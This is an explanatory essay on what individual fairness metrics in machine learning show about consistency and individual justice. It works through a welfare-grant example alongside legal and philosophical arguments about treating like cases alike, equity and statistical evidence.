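# Individual justice and consistency: what fairness metrics for machine learning can and cannot show

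## What are consistency and individual justice, and what is a fairness metric?

Fairness metrics are numbers that researchers, companies and auditors use to judge whether a machine-learning system treats people fairly. One family of these metrics is called "individual fairness", and writers often connect it with two much older principles from ethics and law that are easy to confuse. Consistency is the principle that decision-makers should treat cases alike when the cases are alike in the relevant respects. Individual justice is the principle that decision-makers should judge a person on the particulars of their own case, not by a generalisation from other cases.

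Ana, Ben and Cora each apply to a welfare office for a hardship grant, a one-off payment for people who cannot meet their basic costs. A machine-learning model gives each application a score between 0 and 1, and the office approves anyone who scores at or above the cut-off of 0.50. Cora scores 0.51 and gets the grant. Ana and Ben both score 0.42 and are refused. Their recorded features, the attributes that the model takes as input, are identical. But Ben has just lost his income because he stopped work to care for a dying parent, and the form has no field for that.

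Both of them complain. Ana's complaint is "Cora is almost the same as me." Ben's is "You did not look at my case."

Ana is appealing to consistency and Ben to individual justice, so their complaints call for different answers. The office can answer Ana by approving her or by pointing to a relevant difference between her and Cora. It could even take Cora's grant away, which would remove the mismatch but leave Ana no better off. Telukunta and Nadendla (2021), in *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions*, accept the same consequence when a bank approves only one of two similar loan applicants, saying that the bank should grant both loans or refuse both. None of these responses would answer Ben's complaint, which is that the office judged him only by his file. Telling him that Ana, whose file matches his, got the same answer wouldn't help either.

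### Comparative and non-comparative justice

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, gave this difference its usual names in a 1974 paper, *Noncomparative Justice*. He began from the old formula that justice gives each person their due, and asked how we find out what a person is due. Wang and Liu (2019), in *Comparativity or Immanence*, summarise the answer: in some cases we can settle it without reference to anyone else, and in others only by reference to how the person stands in relation to other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* illustrates both with a pie. Justice is comparative when the slice John may claim depends on how many others have a claim to the pie and on what principle they are sharing it. It is non-comparative when somebody has already promised John the whole pie, because the promise settles his claim regardless of who else is there.

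One can tell whether a complaint is comparative by imagining that nobody else had applied. If Cora had never applied, Ana could still say that she needs the money, but she could no longer make her actual complaint, so it is comparative. Ben's complaint would stand even if he were the only applicant the office ever had, so it is non-comparative. Feinberg wrote of claims like Ben's that "no new data can upset our judgement about what is his due", where "data" means facts about other people (quoted in Thomas's *Giving Each Person Her Due*, 2012). The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) applies the same distinction to admissions at a music school, where the non-comparative question is whether the decision respects the applicant's own ability to succeed on the violin programme.

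Feinberg did allow that facts about other people can be a reason to withhold what somebody is due, though they cannot change what that person is due. This matters for a hardship fund because the money runs out. Thomas imagines a civil servant who examines each welfare claim on its own merits, pays accordingly, and bankrupts the programme after the first thousand claimants. The civil servant has treated those claimants scrupulously but ignored everyone still in the queue. So an office that listened only to complaints like Ben's would go wrong too, and sometimes it is impossible to satisfy both kinds of complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of several candidates who deserve an academic honour about equally when there are fewer honours than candidates. Honouring only some of them is unjust by comparison, but honouring none treats them all worse than they deserve.

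Feinberg conceded that comparative and non-comparative justice often mix. Wang and Liu object that non-comparative justice is supposed to measure each person against an objective standard, but a standard is normally a rule, and people make rules for whole populations. The objection has some force, and it shows why Feinberg's terms do not perfectly match consistency and individual justice. Suppose the office scrapped its model and paid the grant to anyone whose income last year fell below a fixed sum. That rule would settle Ben's claim without reference to Ana or Cora, so it is non-comparative in form, but it would miss what happened to him just as completely as the model did. Individual justice therefore requires more than leaving other people out of the judgement, because the judgement must also take in the particulars of the person's own case. Consistency is only one part of comparative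 justice, which also covers how to divide a good among people.

### From a form to a decision

*What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard notation. Each person is represented by a feature vector, *x*, which is a list of numbers. A decision rule is a function, *f*, that assigns a decision to every possible *x*. In a system like the welfare office's, *f* first uses a model to turn the features into a score, then applies a cut-off to turn the score into a yes or a no.

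Suppose the office's model has only two features, the number of overdue bills and the share of last year's income spent on rent. The score estimates the probability that the applicant is in serious hardship. A very crude model might start everybody at 0.06, then add 0.09 for each overdue bill and 0.06 for each tenth of income spent on rent.

| Applicant | Overdue bills | Income spent on rent | Score | Decision |
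|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 30% | 0.06 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.42 | Refusal |
| Ben | 2 | 30% | 0.06 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.42 | Refusal |
| Cora | 3 | 30% | 0.06 + 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.51 | Approval |

A training procedure sets weights such as the 0.09, rather than someone at the office choosing them by hand. It finds the weights that best fit past applicants whose circumstances the office already knows, and the model then applies those weights to new people. Real models have many more features and combine them in less transparent ways, but they are also fitted to past cases.

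In the table, Ana and Ben have the same *x*, so any function of *x* gives them the same score, whatever its weights. Retraining the model on more applicants, with the same two fields, would not give them different scores. Ana and Cora differ by one overdue bill and their scores differ by 0.09, yet one gets the whole grant and the other gets none of it. Whether the office treated them similarly depends on whether one compares their scores or the decisions, and a metric can use either.

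### What the metrics measure

A fairness metric is a number computed from records of people's features, scores and decisions, often with each person's social group and sometimes with what later turned out to be true of them. According to *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020), the earliest fairness metrics in machine learning came out of "discrimination-aware data mining" in the mid-2000s and compared groups. Metrics that compare a statistic between social groups, such as women and men, are still called group fairness metrics. Three of them come up very often.

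Statistical parity holds when the office approves the same proportion of applicants in every group. Equal error rates hold when the office wrongly refuses people who are in hardship equally often in every group, and likewise wrongly approves people who are not. Calibration holds when scores are equally reliable in every group, so that of the people who score about 0.42, some 42 in every 100 really are in serious hardship, whichever group they come from. (The last name is a little slippery. Telukunta and Nadendla use "calibration" for a neighbouring measure, the share of approved people who truly qualify.)

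The measures require different information. An auditor can calculate statistical parity from decisions and group membership alone. Error rates and calibration also require the truth about each applicant, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that this is not always available once a model is in use. A welfare office that never follows up the people it refuses does not know how many of them were in hardship, so it would not count Ben as an error.

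Statistical parity, the simpler measure, has a different weakness, which is that it ignores who is approved within each group. Suppose 400 people from the city and 100 from the countryside apply, and the office approves 120 and 30 of them. Both approval rates are 30%, so statistical parity is perfect. If Ben and Cora both live in the city and the office gives the grant to Ben instead of Cora, it has still approved 120 of 400, and parity is unchanged. Choosing the 120 at random would also give the same result. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* reaches the related conclusion that this metric, which it calls demographic parity, may indicate fairness even though a model treats the groups differently.

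Individual fairness is a family of measures that require people who are similar with respect to the task to get similar predictions or decisions. Binns reports that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the first recognisable version in 2012 because an office could achieve statistical parity by approving people at random from a disadvantaged group while passing over better-qualified applicants from any group. In a loan example from *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), a lender violates individual fairness if it treats two applicants differently when they have nearly identical values for the attributes that matter. To measure this, an auditor can, for instance, compare each person's result with the average result of the people whose records are most like theirs, which is how *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) expresses the idea.

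This is close to Ana's complaint turned into a calculation. Despite the name, its connection to Ben's complaint is much less clear. Ben-David and colleagues argue that every fairness notion, group or individual, has to rest on comparisons between people. They imagine that a university rejects a student, who later graduates with distinction from a similar university. That success may show only that the first university made a mistake. The charge of unfairness becomes more convincing if the student can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades. Under their formal definition, a fairness notion must return "fair" when the data contain only one feature vector, since there is nothing to compare. A data set containing only Ben would pass, and so would one containing only Ana and Ben, because they share the same feature vector.

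Ben-David and colleagues openly treat the correctness of a decision about one person as a matter of non-comparative justice, and they reserve the word "fairness" for the rest. That choice of vocabulary is reasonable, but an applicant who reads that a system is "individually fair" has no reason to suspect that the term doesn't cover whether their own decision was correct. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) consider it a defect that virtually all the field's ideals of fairness are comparative, because such ideals don't account for legitimate non-comparative complaints.

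One attempt to fill the gap is Telukunta and Nadendla's non-comparative metric, which measures how far the system's output for each person is from the output that a human auditor thinks the person should get. It doesn't compare applicants with each other. Telukunta and Nadendla acknowledge that the result is only as good as the auditor, and they devote part of the paper to estimating auditors' biases. The auditor also works from the same input attributes as the model, so an auditor who reads only Ben's form will learn nothing about his parent.

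*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) concludes that metrics make discussions of justice more concrete but cannot replace judgement. That conclusion does not specify what a particular metric establishes about a particular principle. Binns offers a more specific account in a table that pairs technical measures with philosophical ideas. The table matches individual fairness with both consistency and individual justice, but a note adds that this measure "only superficially reflects" individual justice. Both that claim and the link with consistency, which seems safer, need testing.

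Does a good score on a fairness metric guarantee that the decision-maker honoured either principle? The score here is the metric's result for the whole system, not an applicant's score of 0.42 or 0.51. The answer is no if there is one possible case in which the metric gives a perfect result and the office has still broken the principle, although a good score might remain useful evidence even then. Each principle needs a separate answer, since an office can satisfy Ana and still owe Ben a hearing.

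## What does treating like cases alike require?

Writers usually trace the maxim "treat like cases alike" to Book V of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle's own formula is about dividing things up. A just distribution, he argued, involves at least two people and two shares, and the shares must stand in the same ratio as the people's merit:

merit of A ÷ merit of B = share of A ÷ share of B

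Suppose a fund has £900 for two households, merit means need, and the first household's need is twice the second's. The first should get £600 and the second £300. An even split would be unjust on Aristotle's view, because he objected to giving equal shares to people of unequal merit as well as to giving unequal shares to people of equal merit. The modern maxim, "treat like cases alike", covers the special case in which the two merits are equal, so the shares must be equal too.

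Christopher Peters (1996), in *Foolish Consistency*, calls it misleading to credit Aristotle with the modern maxim that like cases should be treated alike, because for Aristotle equal shares only reflected giving each person what they merited. *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, an article on equality before the law, raises the same doubt. Aristotle also wrote that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but democrats take merit to be free birth, oligarchs wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats excellence, so they can all apply the same rule of proportion and arrive at quite different distributions.

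The welfare office's grant doesn't fit the ratio, because it is all or nothing. Even if the scores measured need perfectly, Cora's need would be only about a fifth greater than Ana's (0.51 against 0.42), yet Cora gets the whole grant.

### The emptiness objection

The best-known objection to the maxim starts from the question that divided Aristotle's democrats and oligarchs. H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, wrote in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the idea of justice combines the constant precept "Treat like cases alike" with "a shifting or varying criterion" for deciding which cases are alike. Nobody can use the precept without the criterion because, as Sinclair explains in writing about common-law precedent, any two cases have something in common and no two are identical in every respect. They at least happen at different times, and usually to different people. Whether one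 overdue bill makes Ana and Cora unlike depends on how much a bill matters to hardship, and nobody can work that out from the maxim.

*Concept, Principle, and Norm* describes a court that gives convicted people with some property P prison sentences 25% longer than it gives everyone else, all else being equal. If P is having planned the crime in advance, and planning deserves a sentence 25% longer, the court has not treated anybody unequally, but if P is having certain parents, it has treated people unequally. The difference in sentences is the same in both cases, so whether the treatment is unequal depends on whether P ought to matter.

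The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen concluded that equality before the law means only that courts should draw no distinctions that the law does not draw, which he thought had hardly anything to do with equality. *Concept, Principle, and Norm* groups Kenneth Winston's *On Treating Like Cases Alike* (1974) with this criticism. If the criticism is right, an official who correctly applies a rule to everyone it covers has already treated like cases alike, and the maxim adds no further duty.

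Peter Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, gave the objection its sharpest form, which is that the maxim is a tautology. Peters restates the argument with a statute under which people may practise law if, and only if, they pass the bar exam. It goes like this:

1. Start with the principle that people who are alike are entitled to the same treatment.
2. It isn't enough for X and Y to be alike in just any way. Being the same height has no bearing on whether they may practise law. They must be alike by the standard that governs the treatment, and the statute makes that standard the exam.
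3. So "alike" means "equally entitled to practise law".
4. Put that back into the principle, and it reads: people who are equally entitled to practise law are equally entitled to practise law.

The last line is true, but it would be just as true under an unjust statute. Westen concluded that lawyers and philosophers should stop using the language of equality, because it adds nothing once they have the standard and tends to confuse them until then.

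Erwin Chemerinsky replied in *In Defense of Equality* (1983) that this proves only the obvious point that equality is not enough by itself. He argued that we still need the principle because no other concept tells us that a difference in treatment matters. Westen's argument suggests an answer. If the rules entitle Ana to the grant, the office wronged her by refusing it, and she can say so without mentioning Cora. But Ana doesn't know how the office's rules work. Cora's approval may be her only sign that something has gone wrong, and it gives her grounds to demand an explanation. So the comparison is useful as evidence, but Chemerinsky claims more for it than that.

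Whether two cases are alike could depend on their facts, on the reasons those facts give the court, or on the set of decisions the court may permissibly make. *Concept, Principle, and Norm* chooses the permissible decisions. Two cases with different facts can call for the same sentence, and if likeness depended on the facts, the court would have to find some way of treating them differently. If likeness depends on the permissible decisions, we must know how the court ought to treat each case on its own before we can say whether two cases are alike. Feinberg had similarly said that in some contexts non-comparative justice supplies the standard of relevance for comparative justice. Ana's and Ben's files match, but if Ben's lost income is a reason to pay the grant, their cases may never have been alike.

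### When reasons do not settle the matter

In *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* (2004), Andrei Marmor agrees that the maxim is redundant wherever reasons fully determine a decision, because the same reasons will lead to the same decision in the next like case. But reasons sometimes leave a decision partly open, and he looks for the maxim's force in those cases. Suppose a court sentences an armed robber to ten years, when any term between eight and twelve would have been proportionate. May a different court sentence another robber, identical in every relevant respect, to twelve?

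The man sentenced to twelve years can complain only that the other man got ten, not that twelve is too many. One of Marmor's two arguments for him is that he might reasonably suspect the judge of prejudice, and a matching sentence would reassure him. Marmor thinks this argument is weak, because a prejudiced judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases, and published reasons and appeals probably protect people better.

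The other consideration is predictability. It matters a lot in tax law, because people plan around their taxes, but there is no reason for criminal law to help robbers predict their punishment. Predictability also has a drawback. Courts sometimes have to choose between values that have no common measure, such as economic efficiency and environmental protection, and a court that must repeat its first choice can't try the other to see how it turns out. Marmor admits that these considerations are inconclusive and thinks the question may not have a conclusive answer.

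Reasons also leave the welfare office's choice of cut-off partly open. Nothing about hardship makes 0.50 a better line than 0.49 or 0.52, but the office had to draw it somewhere. If it held Ana to 0.50 and the next applicant to 0.40, she would have a grievance even though 0.50 was never the only right number. The case for uniformity looks stronger here than for the robbers, because a caseworker who could move the line for each applicant would be hard to supervise, and the office would learn very little from experimenting on one applicant at a time.

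### Repeating a wrong decision

Under *stare decisis*, the legal doctrine that courts should follow earlier decisions, a court must sometimes repeat a decision that it thinks unjust. Peters distinguishes two defences of this practice. A consequentialist defence rests on what the practice achieves, such as letting people rely on the law. A deontological defence rests on the claim that consistency is good in itself, so a court may weigh it against justice.

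The US Supreme Court used both within about a year. In *James B. Beam Distilling Co. v. Georgia* (1991), it held that its 1984 ruling against a discriminatory liquor tax in Hawaii also covered taxes that Georgia had collected before the ruling. The leading opinion, by Justice David Souter, appealed to the principle that similar litigants should get the same treatment. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court kept the core of *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision on abortion, largely because people had relied on that decision and overturning it would damage the Court's standing. Souter was one of the authors of that opinion too. (The Court overruled both abortion decisions in 2022.)

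Peters accepts the consequentialist defence and rejects the other. *Equality Revisited* (1997) describes a version of the maxim that isn't a tautology, on which the fact that one person was treated a certain way is itself a reason to treat a similar person the same way. This version makes a difference when the first treatment was wrong. Suppose the office mistakenly approved Dev in January, although he wasn't in hardship. In February Eli applies in the same circumstances. The principle gives the office a reason to pay Eli, even though by any sensible standard he has no claim to the money.

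Peters argues that this principle produces both injustice and contradiction. In Eli's case, the result is unjust because money for people in hardship goes to someone who isn't in hardship. If the office correctly refused a hundred people like Eli last year, the principle is also contradictory, because it gives the office a reason to refuse him as well as a reason to pay him. Peters adds that ordinary justice explains our reactions better. People who oppose a racially discriminatory statute do so because they think race is irrelevant to how the law should treat anyone, and they don't need a separate principle of equality to reach that view.

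Someone who feels that Eli has at least a small grievance may not find this decisive. But Eli would have his best argument if the office had published Dev's approval as guidance and he had turned down a loan because of it. Peters can take that reliance into account, because it is a consequence of the earlier decision.

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, asked for a different kind of consistency. He had once argued that courts should give weight to precedent because it is fair to treat like cases alike, but in *Law's Empire* (1986) he relied on what he called integrity, which requires a court to decide each case on principles that also make sense of its other decisions. His example of what violates integrity was a "checkerboard" law, such as one that permits abortion to women born in odd years and forbids it to women born in even years. Such a law might be a fair compromise, since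 each side gets half of what it wants, but no single principle could justify both halves.

Integrity would count against the welfare office paying people who stop work because they are ill but refusing people who stop work to nurse a parent, unless the office could state a principle that separates the two groups. This requires more than matching outcomes, and integrity would help Ben if anyone at the office knew his story. Peters objects that integrity suits legislatures better than courts, and that it is only ordinary justice. If so, it can't justify an unjust decision either. Even if Peters is right, Dworkin's test can still catch bad reasons, because an office that can't state any principle behind two of its decisions has probably got one of them wrong.

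### Treating unlike cases alike

Dev and Eli are assumed to be alike, but real cases seldom match so well. Frederick Schauer's 2018 symposium paper, *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, argues that courts rarely face exactly the question that an earlier court answered. A judge who follows a precedent is usually treating two somewhat different cases as alike. His example is Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented in 1965 when the Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives. Eight years later, in *Roe*, Stewart accepted that decision as binding and voted with the majority. Schauer reads Stewart as putting contraception and abortion in the same category even though they plainly differ.

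According to Schauer, a system of precedent suppresses relevant differences as well as trivial ones. A judge who finds a difference trivial, and who agrees with the earlier decision, will decide the new case the same way without any doctrine of precedent. The doctrine changes the result only when the judge would otherwise have decided differently, either because the earlier decision looks mistaken or because the new case differs in a way that seems to matter.

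Schauer doesn't regard ignoring some relevant differences as a defect, because it gives a legal system stability, predictability and a check on individual decision-makers. It also lets judges who disagree with one another produce a coherent body of law. A pass/fail exam involves a similar trade-off, since excellent and barely adequate students get the same result.

Ben loses out in a trade like this. The office counts everyone whose form matches as alike, so a caseworker who strictly follows past practice can't take his lost income into account. The office could add a field for caring duties and apply it consistently, but some later applicant will have a misfortune that the new form doesn't cover. Consistency can therefore work against attention to the particular case, which is why Aristotle wanted equity to correct general rules where they fit badly.

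### A formal version of the maxim

Schauer agrees with Westen that the maxim is almost completely empty. Benjamin Johnson and Richard Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, conclude that it isn't. They formalize the maxim and derive two substantive principles directly from it, Aristotle's proportionality and Dworkin's integrity, which could not follow from an empty statement. But they find that it determines the outcome of far more cases than its supporters would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable.

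An earlier version of the work, Johnson (2018), drew on metric spaces. A metric space is a set together with a function that gives the distance between any two of its members. A small example, much simpler than a full theory and not Johnson and Jordan's own definition, shows how a maxim about likeness can have so much content once distances come in. Suppose the office pays grants of different sizes and can place every applicant on a scale of need. Write *d*(*x*, *y*) for the distance between two applicants on that scale and *t*(*x*) for what the office pays *x*. One way to read the maxim is that closer cases must get closer treatment:

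if *d*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *z*), then |*t*(*x*) − *t*(*y*)| ≤ |*t*(*x*) − *t*(*z*)|

In its first two cases, the office paid £200 to an applicant with a need of 2 and £400 to an applicant with a need of 4. The third applicant has a need of 3. This applicant's need is equally far from those of the first two, so the payment must be equally far from £200 and £400, which makes it £300.

The next applicant has a need of 5. Needs of 3 and 5 are equally far from 4, so the new payment must differ from £400 by £100, as the payment at 3 does. It must therefore be £300 or £500. Paying £300 would break the rule, because the person at 5 would get the same as the person at 3, while the person at 4, whose need is closer to 3, would get £100 more. The payment must be £500. By the same reasoning, somebody with a need of 10 must get £1,000.

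The payments are now in Aristotle's proportion, since someone with twice the need gets twice the money. The rule alone guarantees only that equal increases in need bring equal increases in payment. If the first two payments had been £300 and £400, each further point of need would have added £50, and the payments would not have been proportional to need. The payments also resemble integrity, because past decisions and one principle together settle every new case. The rule isn't empty, since it forbids paying £350 to the person at 3.

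But those two early decisions have fixed the office's policy for everyone. The office can't cap payments at £600 or give extra help to people in the most desperate need. If the caseworker who set the first two payments was careless, the rule extends the mistake to every later applicant, which is Peters's worry about precedent on a larger scale. Few people who like the maxim mean anything so strict.

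Yes-or-no decisions are harder to reconcile with a strict rule that similar people must be treated similarly. Suppose the minimum driving age is 17. Someone who turns 17 tomorrow is almost identical, in maturity and everything else relevant to driving, to someone who turned 17 today. Yet the law forbids the younger one to drive and gives the older one the same permission as a 60-year-old. Moving the cutoff by a day would create the same problem for a different pair of teenagers. If a one-day difference in age can never justify different treatment, the same reasoning applies to every possible cutoff, so the law must either let people of every age drive or let nobody drive.

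Hardly anyone thinks this makes a driving age unjust. Officials can check a birth date in seconds, whereas assessing every teenager's maturity would be slow and would leave room for favouritism. These are good arguments for a sharp line, but they are independent of the maxim and have to override it. Its defenders could reply that being 17 is itself the relevant likeness, so the two teenagers are not like cases. But that reply would work just as well for a driving age of 40, because any line satisfies the maxim if the line itself defines who is alike. The defenders can either keep the maxim strict and give up sharp lines, or loosen it until Westen's objection applies again.

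Johnson and Jordan's result therefore answers only part of that objection. In the example, the rule greatly constrained the payments once the office had a scale of need, but somebody still had to supply the scale. If the office decided that the gap between 4 and 5 was twice the gap between 3 and 4, the payments would change. Johnson's 2018 verdict, harsher than the published one, was that the maxim is always "either unhelpful or pernicious" in theory, and that anyone who uses it in practice must justify doing so by some other value.

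### What consistency can still require

Suppose the office does have a sound standard for who should get the grant. If Ana and Cora both meet it, or both fall short, and only Cora gets the money, the office has normally made a mistake about one of them. There may be no mistake if more than one decision is proper, as with Marmor's robbers, or if the fund is too small to pay both, in which case the office might have to draw lots. Apart from these exceptions, consistency is necessary for justice, but it is not sufficient. Adam Perry, who defends following precedent, likewise holds in *Precedent and Fairness* (2023) that fairness favours treating like cases alike if that means treating them correctly.

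Consistency is far from sufficient, since an office that refused every applicant would be perfectly consistent. Foran (2022), in *The cornerstone of our law*, calls this the "levelling-down" objection, which also applies to taking Cora's grant away. So Ana can't win her argument just by comparing herself with Cora. She also has to show that one overdue bill is a poor reason to give one of them the whole grant and the other nothing, which requires a view about what hardship is and whom the fund is meant to help.

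## What does it mean to judge someone as an individual?

In Book 5, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that every law is general, but some situations don't fit any general statement. Legislators write for the usual case. When an unusual one comes up, Aristotle thought, the judge should decide it as the legislator would have done "had he been present". He called this equity and defined it as "a correction of law where it is defective owing to its universality". He compared it to the lead rulers that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

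Equity lets a judge finish the legislator's work in a case the legislator didn't foresee, but not overrule a law for being unwise. To finish that work, the judge has to know what the law was for. Aristotle therefore ranked equity above legal justice but not above absolute justice. Legal justice, as *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice* explains, is the kind suited to making and applying laws, and it falls short of absolute justice partly because all law is universal.

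A caseworker who applied equity to Ben's case would ask what the founders of the hardship fund would have said about someone who gives up his wages to nurse a dying parent. Since the fund exists for hardship like his, they would probably have paid him.

### From correcting rules to distrusting generalisations

Modern writers usually mean something broader. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Schauer discusses what he calls "individualised" or "particularised" justice, which, as Binns summarises it, requires officials to assess people one at a time rather than by rules drawn from earlier, similar cases. Schauer didn't endorse this idea. He thought the common belief that it is wrong to rely on statistically sound generalisations about people "may not even be plausible" (quoted in Beeghly, *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, 2018).

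German lawyers call the idea *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, "justice in the particular case". Gabriele Britz used the word in the title of a 2008 book about the limits that German constitutional law sets on statistical discrimination, which means treating someone according to what is generally true of a group. *Differences that make a difference* gives the example of a well-qualified young woman who pleads, "Don't judge me by my group!" She has never considered leaving a job to raise children, but a prospective employer might expect her to because of her age and sex.

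Aristotle's judge already knows the facts and corrects a rule that gives the wrong result for them, whereas the young woman objects to how the employer formed a belief about her. Ben could object on either ground, because the office's rule left out a fact that should have counted, and the office inferred from other people's histories that he probably wasn't in serious hardship.

American courts have used the language of individual treatment for both purposes and for others. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), Hawaii had allowed only people with certain ancestry to vote in an election. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Rice, a citizen of Hawaii who lacked that ancestry. According to the official report of the case, being judged by ancestry instead of merit "demeans a person's dignity and worth". Binns cites the case for the view that it is disrespectful to decide about one person by generalising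 from similar people. But Hawaii wasn't predicting anything about Rice. The Court objected to race as a qualification for voting, so the case gives little support to someone who objects to a prediction from overdue bills.

Shin (2016), in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons Over Groups*, finds two rules behind the phrase in American discrimination law. One invalidates inferences about people from their membership in legally protected groups, and the other forbids treating people differently to promote a group's interests or equality between groups. Neither would help Ben, since having two overdue bills doesn't put him in a protected group.

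*United States v. Shonubi* is closer to his situation. A jury had convicted Charles Shonubi of smuggling heroin. His sentence depended on how much he had carried over eight trips, but officers had caught him with heroin only on the last. The trial court first multiplied the amount from that trip by eight. When an appeal court rejected this, the prosecution offered statistics about other couriers caught at the same airport using the same method. Judge Jon Newman sent the case back again in 1997 because the analyses "relate to drug trafficking generally and not to Shonubi specifically" (quoted in Jorgensen, *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, 2021).

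### Five readings of the principle

Newman's demand for specific evidence and Ben's demand that somebody look at his case could each mean several things. People have defended at least five interpretations.

On the no-generalising reading, a decision-maker must not draw conclusions about one person from what other people did. Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson defended Newman in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001) by objecting that evidence about a class of people isn't specific to the individual. Binns also adopts this reading when he says that individual justice means assessing each case on its own and "disregarding any previous knowledge" from earlier ones. If this reading is correct, the office wronged Ben simply by scoring him with weights fitted to past applicants, and it wronged Cora in the same way even though it paid her.

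Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's all-information reading is much more permissive. He proposed in 2011 that we treat someone as an individual if, and only if, we base our treatment of them on all the relevant information reasonably available to us, and he explicitly included statistical information. Whether the office failed Ben then depends on what information it could reasonably have obtained. Adding a question to the form would have cost almost nothing, but visiting every applicant at home might have used up the fund.

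The conduct reading requires a judgement to respond to the person's own choices. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, says that this means respecting people as autonomous, that is, as people who direct their own lives, and that it doesn't require giving up inductive generalisation. His definition, quoted by Beeghly, has two conditions. Under the character condition, a judge must give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how someone has used her autonomy to shape her life. Under the agency condition, a judgement about her choices must not disparage her capacity to make them.

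Beeghly illustrates the agency condition with a guest at a party who predicts that a woman will pick up a baby. If the guest believes that biology compels women to love babies, the prediction violates the condition even if it comes true. If the guest believes only that women generally love babies, the prediction need not violate the condition, because the woman remains free not to pick up the baby.

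Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, is stricter than Eidelson. In a passage Jorgensen quotes, he accepts that an observer might think a member of a high-risk group is very likely to offend, but denies that the state may call anyone dangerous until their own criminal conduct has shown that they are.

The conduct reading suits criminal trials, where the question is what somebody did, but it fits Ben's case less well. He chose to stop work to care for his parent, but the grant depends on need. If he had lost his job because his employer went bankrupt, he would have the same complaint without having made any choice.

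On the equity reading, officials may apply general rules as long as someone has the power to depart from a rule when it does not fit the case. This is Aristotle's view, and it also underlies the common demand for a human who can override an algorithm. The office could still use its model for most applicants. Ben's complaint would be that nobody could set the result aside, although giving officials that power also has drawbacks.

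Jorgensen argues that the right to be treated as an individual is a claim to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of public law, which makes it more about burdens than evidence. The state must be able to justify its procedures to each person subject to them, and good average results alone are not enough. If some people with a certain feature commit crimes, that doesn't weaken the claim of others with the same feature to be left alone.

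Jorgensen allows the state to use a feature for prediction in criminal law only under three conditions:

- **Control:** people can deliberately change or avoid the feature.
- **Transparency:** people know that the state uses it, and understand the basis for decisions well enough to criticise them.
- **Burdens:** any unavoidable extra burden brings greater benefits to the same people who bear it.

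Race, sex and age fail the control condition, and so does living in a high-crime neighbourhood, because many residents have little real chance of leaving. Jorgensen also thinks careful attention to the individual isn't enough. A judge might study a defendant's circumstances carefully and then set bail at $10,000, the median in the figures Jorgensen cites. That is about eight months' income for the typical jailed defendant, so poor defendants stay in jail when people with more money could pay and be released.

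Jorgensen wrote this for criminal law, and it doesn't apply neatly to a grant. The closest equivalent would be to ask whether it is fair for carers to be worse off because the form leaves out caring.

### The prison yard and the blue bus

Two imaginary cases dominate the debate about whether courts may generalise. Chiao (2023) describes both in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*. In the first, a hundred prisoners are in a yard. Ninety-nine of them attack a guard and one refuses, but no evidence shows which one. The state prosecutes Jones, who was in the yard. In the second, a bus hits a pedestrian who can't identify it, and she sues the Blue Bus Company because it runs 90% of the buses in the area.

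Most people think that Jones should go free and that the bus company should win, even though the probability that Jones is guilty is 99% and the probability that the bus was blue is 90%. Courts have tended to agree, as in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), the real case that inspired the bus example. Both probabilities would be high enough if proof were only a matter of probability. *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023) reports that, on this interpretation, American criminal courts require a probability of roughly 90–95% and civil courts anything above 50%.

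In *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, published under the name Bolinger, Jorgensen compares two cases. In the first, 95 of the 100 prisoners in a yard joined an attack. In the second, only one prisoner attacked, and an eyewitness who is right 85% of the time identifies a particular prisoner as the attacker. The eyewitness seems to provide enough evidence for a conviction and the head count doesn't, although the head count makes an individual prisoner's guilt more probable.

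Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that good evidence has a causal connection with what the defendant did. A witness names the blue bus because she saw it, while the company's share of the market has no causal connection with the accident. Chiao replies that the prison statistics depend on what Jones did. If he had stayed out of the attack, the count would have been 98 out of 100 instead of 99.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test, called sensitivity. Evidence for a claim is sensitive if we probably wouldn't have it if the claim were false. If Jones had refused to join in, an eyewitness would probably not have named him. But he would still have been in the yard, so the court would still have thought him almost certainly guilty.

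Schmidt and colleagues prefer the account of Martin Smith, who asks whether a mistake would need explaining. If a clear video shows Jones hitting the guard and he is innocent, there must be an explanation, such as tampering. If he is the one prisoner in a hundred who refused, there is nothing to explain, because one of the hundred had to be innocent. Smith's test has the advantage that a court can apply it without first knowing whether Jones is guilty.

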